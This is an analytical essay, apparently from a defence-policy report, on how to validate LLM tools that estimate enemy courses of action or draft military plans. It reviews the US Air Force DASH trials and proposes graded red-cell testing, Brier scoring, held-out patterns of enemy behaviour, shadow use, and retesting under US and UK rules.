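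Students were also more willing to use the LLM outside their own specialities. An Army artillery officer was much keener to use it when the exercise assigned him to logistics or information planning. The people who rely most on an answer may therefore be the least able to find a mistake in it. The staff-college group that had to choose among five enemy courses of action without an intelligence officer was in that position.

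Expert judgements of realism, which NSI used as one test of its AI-powered adversary, have a similar weakness. Experts can spot an LLM moving a tank division across a lake, but they also use doctrine to decide what is realistic. If Dougherty is right about what analysts expected of Russia, experts in January 2022 would have judged an AI adversary unrealistic for sending small, unsupported units into ambushes, though the Russian army did much the same a month later. To find out whether an LLM can stand in for a particular leader or army, testers have to compare its choices with that leader's or army's actual decisions, preferably ones made after the model's training ended.

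### The Air Force's trials of machine-made plans

The U.S. Air Force has run trials called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which companies supply AI tools and military staff compare them with ordinary planning. The Air Force team that leads the trials also develops the command network such tools are meant to join, and much of the published information comes from the Air Force's press office. The trials concern friendly courses of action, such as how to strike a target or where to send aircraft when their base is damaged.

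*Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025) reports on the second trial, held in August 2025. According to the U.S. Air Force, the tools produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams of people. Two companies each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The tools were "on par" with the human teams in accuracy. In one case, 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, and the Air Force says a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent.

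If 70 per cent of the options worked, 1,800 out of 6,000 would not, and somebody would have to find them. Major General Robert Claude told Breaking Defense (2025) that people would have to check the plans' viability "for the foreseeable future".

Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that in the third trial, in September 2025, 97 per cent of the best tool's courses of action were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 per cent of those from human planners. The planners typically took about 19 minutes, while the tools took less than a minute. The organisers also looked for invented facts in the tools' answers and found none.

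The trial compared the best machine with ordinary human performance. Six companies and one Air Force team took part, and the best of several results tends to overstate how good a tool is. If seven equally good tools each produced 20 plans, and each plan had an 80 per cent chance of being valid, the highest score would average about 91 per cent. That much luck cannot explain the whole gap between 97 and 48 per cent, but the conditions of the trial may explain much of the rest.

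Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, explained those conditions in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately took the human planners outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. Most knew air operations, but the problems also included protecting a drifting warship and investigating an unexplained electronic signal. One participant was a junior airman with no experience in electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so its software could use them. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

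The order of the games can also favour the tool. In one Air Force trial that Breaking Defense describes, American and Canadian staff first worked through a scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. Any improvement in the second game could therefore have come partly from practice. RAID's organisers reduced this problem by changing the order between pairs.

Even a fair DASH trial would have measured the ability to produce a workable plan, not the ability to predict the enemy. Judges can call an airstrike plan viable if the aircraft have enough fuel, arrive on time and carry suitable weapons, without testing it against an enemy. In the third trial, people and machines received about 20 pages of material, including the probability that each missile or jammer would defeat a given target. A tool that applied those probabilities correctly could produce a valid plan. If the enemy had moved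 its air defences or kept its radars off, the probabilities might no longer apply, and the plan could still receive a high grade but fail when carried out.

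## Validating the tool before operational use

None of these trials shows how often the tool is right when the enemy departs from doctrine, which the division's commander needs to know. To find out, his staff or a test unit would have to validate the tool themselves. Most of the steps are ordinary practice in software testing, weather forecasting or military simulation. The biggest proposal is for testers to control how far the enemy departs from doctrine, which no published test of an enemy-estimate tool seems to have done.

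| Step | Established practice | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the intended use | Official rules already require it | Name the enemy and the decision |
| 2. Hold out test material | Testers withhold data from developers | Hold out whole patterns of enemy behaviour |
| 3. Play against a red cell | RAID's red cell played freely | The red cell departs from doctrine by set degrees |
| 4. Compare with baselines | RAID's testers used a human staff | Add the plain template and equal probabilities |
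| 5. Score the results | Forecasters use calibration and the Brier score | Also score missing courses, alarms and staff decisions |
| 6. Run shadow use | Software companies do this with new models | Apply it to enemy estimates |
| 7. Set limits and triggers | Official rules require monitoring and retesting | Limit use by the enemy's degree of departure |

### Stating the intended use

In Instruction 5000.61, the U.S. Department of Defense, or DoD (2024), requires its organisations to approve each model or simulation for a "specific intended use", which states the problems the user wants to address, how the user will apply the model and what kind of output it produces. In the river example, the intended use might be to estimate whether the 4th Brigade will attack, by what means and where, up to 72 hours ahead, to help a division commander decide whether to commit his reserve. A good validation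 result for that use would not show that the tool is reliable for another army, a single enemy company or a forecast for next month.

The testers should also define failure before they see any results. One serious failure is a confident miss, in which the tool assigns a probability above 90 per cent to a course of action the enemy does not take. Even a well-calibrated tool will produce some confident misses, but in fewer than one trial in ten. DoD Manual 5000.102 (2024) likewise calls for setting acceptance criteria, including the acceptable uncertainty, at the start of the process for simulations that support operational tests.

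### Holding out whole patterns of behaviour

A tool that has learned from 50 exercises in which the enemy bridged every river can do well on a new river by repeating what it has seen, if the enemy bridges that one too. To find out how the tool handles a boat crossing, testers have to remove every boat crossing from its training data, example plans and documents, then test it on boat crossings. They can repeat this for each enemy pattern they know of. For five patterns, a tool that trains on exercise records has to be retrained five times, while a tool that reads documents in its prompt needs only five edited sets of documents.

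Official guidance partly provides for testing a tool on unfamiliar enemy behavior. In Manual 5000.101, on the operational testing of AI-enabled systems, DoD (2024) requires an independent test set that developers never see and that shares no "common instance" with the training data. A bridging attack on a different river would count as a new instance, so this rule alone would allow a test that uses only familiar patterns of attack. But the test set must also include examples from outside the range of the training data, and a pattern of attack withheld from training would meet that requirement.

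Testers cannot hold anything out of an LLM's general training data, which includes many accounts of boat crossings, so they need test cases that do not appear in that data.

### Past battles and models that have read about them

Military history is a convenient source of test cases because historians have already established what each side did, but an LLM's training data often includes their accounts. For example, a model trained in 2025 might be asked to take the position of an analyst on 23 February 2022 and predict what the Russian units in Belarus will do. It may answer "attack Kyiv" because its training data described the attack, without inferring anything from the units' positions.

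This contamination is particularly misleading in a test of doctrine mismatch. Writers favour surprises, so a model has probably best memorised the battles in which an army abandoned its usual methods. A historical test could therefore make the tool look resistant to mismatch when it is only reproducing what it memorised about famous cases.

Suppose testers run the tool on 40 battles and it predicts the enemy's course of action correctly in 32, or 80 per cent. They then ask it to identify each battle from the scenario alone. It identifies 30, and its predictions were correct for 27 of those but for only five of the other ten. It cannot recognise a battle that hasn't happened yet, so its accuracy there is probably nearer 50 per cent than 80, although with only ten cases the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 24 to 76 per cent. The ten battles it did not identify may also have been harder.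 Testers can get some idea of whether they were by comparing how well a human staff who don't know any of the battles do on each group.

A model can use memorised details of a battle without naming it, which recognition tests can miss, so testers should also alter the scenarios. They can first change the names, dates and map and check whether accuracy falls. A stronger check is to change a fact that the outcome depended on. For Egypt's crossing of the Suez Canal in October 1973, testers could give the Egyptian army mobile air defences able to protect its tanks deep into Sinai, and enough fuel to get there. If the model still predicts a halt near the canal with the same confidence, its prediction probably comes from memorised accounts of the war.

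The best test material is therefore new or private, such as unpublished exercises, newly written scenarios and battles fought after the model's training ended. Testers also have to cut off the tool's internet access and keep the scenarios from the supplier, which may otherwise train the next version on them.

### A red cell that departs by degrees

For the graded test, the testers use the audit of the tool's sources to list the doctrinal choices on which its estimate depends. The 4th Brigade's attack might have these eight:

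| Doctrinal choice | Possible departure |
|---|---|
| Cross by pontoon bridge | Cross in boats |
| Cross where the banks are firm | Cross through the marsh |
| Move bridging trucks up the night before | Keep them back until infantry hold the far bank |
| Begin with an artillery bombardment | Cross in silence |
| Concentrate on one crossing | Divide the force between two |
| Lead with armoured infantry | Lead with infantry on foot |
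| Keep the reserve behind the main crossing | Place it elsewhere |
| Move the headquarters forward first | Leave it in the rear |

The red cell then plays some trials with none of these choices overturned and others with two, four or all eight. A random draw selects which choices to overturn, because players might otherwise always pick the same two. Playing all 28 possible pairs and 70 possible sets of four would take far too many trials, but 20 trials at each level allow a balanced draw. Each choice comes up five times in the trials with two departures and ten times in those with four, so the testers can also see which departures most reduce the tool's accuracy. The brigade must have the means to carry out each plan, so no plan can include boats it does not own. In some trials the brigade should defend or withdraw, with a similar list of choices for each, because otherwise a tool that always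 predicted an attack would score well.

Ownby and Kott report that before each RAID game, both commanders gave the umpires an outline of their plans. If the red commander does this and also logs any later changes with the time, testers can score the tool's estimates against what the commander actually intended.

The tool, a human staff and two simpler methods then make estimates from the same reports. One simple method picks the course whose doctrinal template matches the most reports. The other gives every course an equal probability. The table shows invented results for four possible courses and 20 trials at each level. Accuracy is how often the course rated most likely was the true one.

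| Choices overturned | Tool | Human staff | Plain template | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 per cent | 80 per cent | 95 per cent | 25 per cent |
| 2 | 75 per cent | 75 per cent | 70 per cent | 25 per cent |
| 4 | 45 per cent | 60 per cent | 30 per cent | 25 per cent |
| 8 | 20 per cent | 40 per cent | 5 per cent | 25 per cent |

On a graph of accuracy against the number of departures from doctrine, the tool's line would start above the staff's and cross below it at two departures. A test using only an enemy that follows doctrine would have shown the tool to be ten points more accurate than the staff. It would also have shown the plain template to be more accurate than both, which would make it hard to justify buying the tool.

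Whether the tool or the staff is better overall depends on how predictable the enemy is. Suppose past operations suggest that the brigade overturns none of the eight choices in 50 per cent of operations, two in 30 per cent, four in 15 per cent and all eight in 5 per cent. The tool would then average 75 per cent and the staff 74 per cent. For a less predictable enemy, with shares of 20, 30, 30 and 20 per cent, the tool would average 58 per cent and the staff 65 per cent.

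Counting departures from doctrine is a crude measure, because boats in the marsh matter more to the division than the location of the brigade's headquarters. The effect of one departure can also depend on the others. A brigade that crosses in boats but still parks its bridging trucks in the quarry departs from doctrine in fewer ways than one that also hides the trucks, yet it may mislead the tool more. The testers should look at the individual trials behind any sharp drop in the graph.

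### Whether a red cell can stand for the enemy

A red cell of retired officers is an imperfect stand-in for the 4th Brigade's commander because its members risk no lives and have probably read much of what the tool's users have read. Garinet and Murphy (2026), in *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education*, warn that scripted opponents can reward officers for recognising patterns in an exercise instead of adapting. They add that realistic, adaptive opponents need experienced players, long preparation and constant attention from instructors.

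Because of this objection, testers cannot claim that a tool that was right in 75 per cent of games will be right against the brigade 75 per cent of the time. The graded test supports a narrower claim about how fast accuracy falls as departures from doctrine increase. The staff estimate separately how far the real brigade will depart, using its compliance record, and can revise that estimate without repeating the games. Testers also learn more from the tool's failures in the games than from its successes. If a few officers can fool the tool by overturning two choices, the brigade's commander probably can too, but a success may only mean that these officers missed the trick he would use.

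To look for such tricks, the testers can add 20 trials in which the red cell does whatever it likes. The umpires then count how many of the eight choices the red cell overturned. If it usually overturned two, but the tool was right in only 40 per cent of these trials instead of 75, the red cell has found a weakness that the list left out. A second red cell with a different background, perhaps specialists who read the enemy's language, would help, as would letting one of the two cells practise against the tool for a week.

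Garinet and Murphy suggest using AI to generate adaptive opponents for officer training. Using such opponents to validate the tool could be circular. If one LLM plays the brigade and another predicts its actions, shared sources could make the predictions look more accurate than they are. An AI red cell could add cheap trials, but only where human players have produced similar results.

### Scoring the predictions

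Accuracy ignores how confident the tool was. The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, takes this into account. For each course *i*, the testers take the probability *p* that the tool gave and subtract an outcome *o*, which is 1 for the course that happened and 0 for the rest. They square the differences and add them up:

B = Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

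A perfect prediction scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. After the drone found bridging trucks in the quarry, the estimate was 19 per cent for a defence, 77 for an attack and 3 for a withdrawal. If the brigade attacks, the score is:

(0.19 − 0)² + (0.77 − 1)² + (0.03 − 0)² = 0.036 + 0.053 + 0.001 = 0.09

If the adversary defends, the score is 1.25. Equal probabilities would score 0.67 in either case. The next table adds an outcome not on the list and shows the effect of reserving 10 per cent for the unmodelled option.

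| What the brigade does | Original estimate | With 10 per cent unmodelled |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks as expected | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Defends | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| Does something not on the list | 1.64 | 1.33 |

The unmodelled share makes the score slightly worse when the tool is right and much better when the list is incomplete. If the tool's other probabilities are sound, the share improves the average score once the enemy does something not on the list in more than about 5 per cent of trials. Testers may also want to use the log score, but not on its own. The original estimate would get an infinite log score in the last case, and one infinite score would make the averages useless for comparing tools.

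Testers need to measure calibration separately for each level of departure from doctrine. Suppose the tool gives its leading course of action a probability of 80 per cent in each of 100 trials and is right in 80 of them. Overall, it looks perfectly calibrated. But the enemy followed doctrine in 60 of those trials, and the tool was right in 57 of them, or 95 per cent. In the other 40, it was right in 23, or 58 per cent. The 80 per cent estimate was therefore too low when the enemy followed doctrine and much too high when it did not. These errors cancelled out only because of the mix of trials the testers happened to choose.

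The testers also record how often the hypothesis set included the course the enemy actually took. They need to settle the wording of the courses beforehand, in as much detail as the decision requires. For a decision about the reserve, that means naming the crossing place.

Testers who measure time to alarm also have to count the departures that triggered no alarm. If the monitor detects 12 of 20 departures after an average of 14 hours, and the brigade crosses undetected in the other eight, the 14-hour average alone would overstate the monitor's performance. The same report should include false alarms from the trials without departures.

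Finally, staffs should be randomly assigned to make the reserve decision with or without the tool. The invented losses used earlier were 10 units for committing the reserve correctly, 60 for committing it wrongly and 25 for holding it. With those losses, a staff that always committed to the tool's leading course, and found the brigade there whenever that course was right, would lose 15 units on average with no departures from doctrine, 22.5 with two, 37.5 with four and 50 with eight. Holding the reserve always loses 25, so on these figures the tool helps up to about two departures and then does harm. Real staffs will not follow the tool every time, so the testers have to watch what they do. DoD's Manual 5000.101 includes a similar check on whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour by the system.

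### How many trials

If a tool has a confident miss in 10 per cent of estimates, the chance of seeing none in 20 independent trials is 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent. About one bad tool in eight would therefore come through with a clean record. The testers can also turn this around and ask how high the failure rate could be after *n* trials without a failure. With 95 per cent confidence, the upper limit is:

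1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For more than about 20 trials, this is close to 3 divided by *n*.

| Trials without a failure | Chance of this if the true rate is 10 per cent | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 per cent | 26 per cent |
| 20 | 12 per cent | 14 per cent |
| 30 | 4 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 60 | 0.2 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 300 | Practically zero | 1 per cent |

One failure in 60 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate to 7.7 per cent. The testers would need 93 trials in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 5 per cent.

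These limits assume independent trials. If six red commanders play ten trials each, results from the same commander will partly reflect that person's habits. A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of trials per commander and *r* is the correlation between results from the same commander. With *r* at 0.2, the 60 trials count as about 21 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 13 per cent even if no failures occur. Thirty commanders playing two trials each would count as 50, so it is better to recruit more commanders than to run more trials with the same ones.

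Twenty trials at each level are enough to reveal a large drop in accuracy. If a tool were equally accurate at two levels, results as far apart as 18 right out of 20 and nine out of 20 would occur less than 1 per cent of the time. Twenty trials are too few to show whether the tool's accuracy differs from the staff's at four departures, where the tool's score of 45 per cent has a confidence interval from 26 to 66 per cent. Showing that the tool meets a 5 per cent limit on confident misses at all four levels would take at least 240 trials in total.

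At RAID's two hours a game, 240 trials would take 12 working weeks. Most could be shortened by leaving out the battle. The red cell would write a plan, a simulator would turn it into sensor reports, and the tool and the staff would give their estimates. The enemy in these short trials couldn't react to friendly moves, so the testers would still need some full games.

### Shadow use, limits and retesting

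In shadow use, the tool works on live reports, but its predictions are sealed so they cannot affect decisions. This is the only step that tests the tool against the real enemy, and it largely avoids contamination because the events have not happened yet when the tool predicts them. People who have not seen the predictions should decide afterwards what the enemy did.

Shadow use is slow because a brigade might make only one major decision a week. Observing 60 would take more than a year, and the enemy could change a good deal in that time. The testers can add smaller predictions, such as whether an artillery battalion will move within 24 hours, but accuracy on these may not carry over to river crossings. Shadow use also cannot reproduce the collection loop, because the staff still choose where to send the drones. The first weeks of real use therefore need extra checks on places the tool rates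 as quiet.

Validation should produce a claim specific enough to disprove. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes organising the evidence for a system around such claims and maintaining them after the system enters service. For the river tool, the claim might be that its leading course is right at least 70 per cent of the time, up to 72 hours ahead, against this brigade, provided the brigade departs from doctrine on no more than two of the eight choices. This claim would need more trials, because 15 correct predictions out of 20 at two departures are not enough to support it. If the brigade's recent crossings show three or four departures, the staff should stop using the tool for the reserve decision, even if its answers still look sensible.

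The testers should retest the tool after any change that could invalidate the claim, such as a new version of the LLM, different documents, a new enemy manual, new bridging equipment or a change of enemy commander, and after any alarm that the staff can't explain. The validation should also expire. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the American research centre CSIS, warns that a system which tested well can fail six months into operational use, as adversaries adapt or the data change. After a minor software update, the testers could repeat a fixed core of 20 trials and save the full set for changes to the model or the enemy.

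### Official rules in late 2026

No official rule examined here requires a test of doctrine mismatch, though several would support one.

Instruction 5000.61 applies most widely. A DoD (2025) guidebook on testing autonomous systems listed it among the applicable policies a year after the instruction's release, and the US Army's *Management of Army Modeling and Simulation* (2025) updated the Army's own validation policy. The instruction covers any "logical representation" of an entity or process that supports DoD decisions, which seems broad enough to include a tool's representation of the enemy. The Defense Intelligence Agency makes the final decision on whether a model represents foreign forces accurately. DoD defines validation as a comparison with the real world, so a tester could use the instruction to justify a graded test. But if the agency knows an enemy mainly through its manuals,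 it could approve a tool because the tool matches those manuals.

Manual 5000.101 comes closer in substance. DoD requires testers to use data from outside the training range and to detect changes in the incoming data, and it requires programme managers to set criteria for retesting after a system enters service. But the manual's independent test set uses existing scenarios, such as those for defence planning, which may contain an enemy that follows its doctrine. The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test methods for them mature, so it does not cover an LLM that drafts enemy estimates or a model that learned by playing against itself. DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the earlier testing done during development, but only as guidance.

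American intelligence agencies also have standards for written analysis. *ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires analysts to explain how a judgement depends on assumptions and, where appropriate, to identify indicators that would change their uncertainty. An analyst who followed it would have to disclose that the river estimate depends on the bridging rule, but nobody would have to test what happens when the rule fails.

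The directive's probability scale defines "likely" as 55 to 80 per cent, so an estimate described that way could fall above or below the commander's 70 per cent threshold. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, an American website on intelligence, has written and edited thousands of assessments and says that very few used the directive's framework and that analysts generally prefer words to percentages. In a validation, the human staff will have to give numbers so that the testers can calculate the staff's Brier score.

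The British rules come closest to requiring the test. The MOD's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which an AI system should work. Developers must test the system across that domain, including realistic edge cases, and show that it behaves safely with inputs from outside it. Assurance must also cover reasonably foreseeable departures from the domain, which for many defence uses may include an adversary's actions.

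What developers must show depends on how the project defines the domain. If the definition includes "an enemy who follows his doctrine", they must show what the tool does when he doesn't. If it mentions only terrain, sensors and unit types, they could meet the rule without varying the enemy's behaviour. MOD also allows developers to argue that an AI system poses no greater risk than the human decisions it replaces, and a staff trained on the same doctrine might be a low standard for that comparison. MOD describes the document as an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. It promises a review at least every two years, so one is due by November 2026.

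Recent American policy has put more emphasis on speed. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that wrote Manual 5000.101 to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. His AI strategy of January 2026 set a goal of deploying the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Neither document added a test of doctrine mismatch. Repeating the 80 graded trials for each new model within 30 days would require almost three a day. The core of 20 would fit easily, but it has a 12 per cent chance of missing a fault that affects one estimate in ten.
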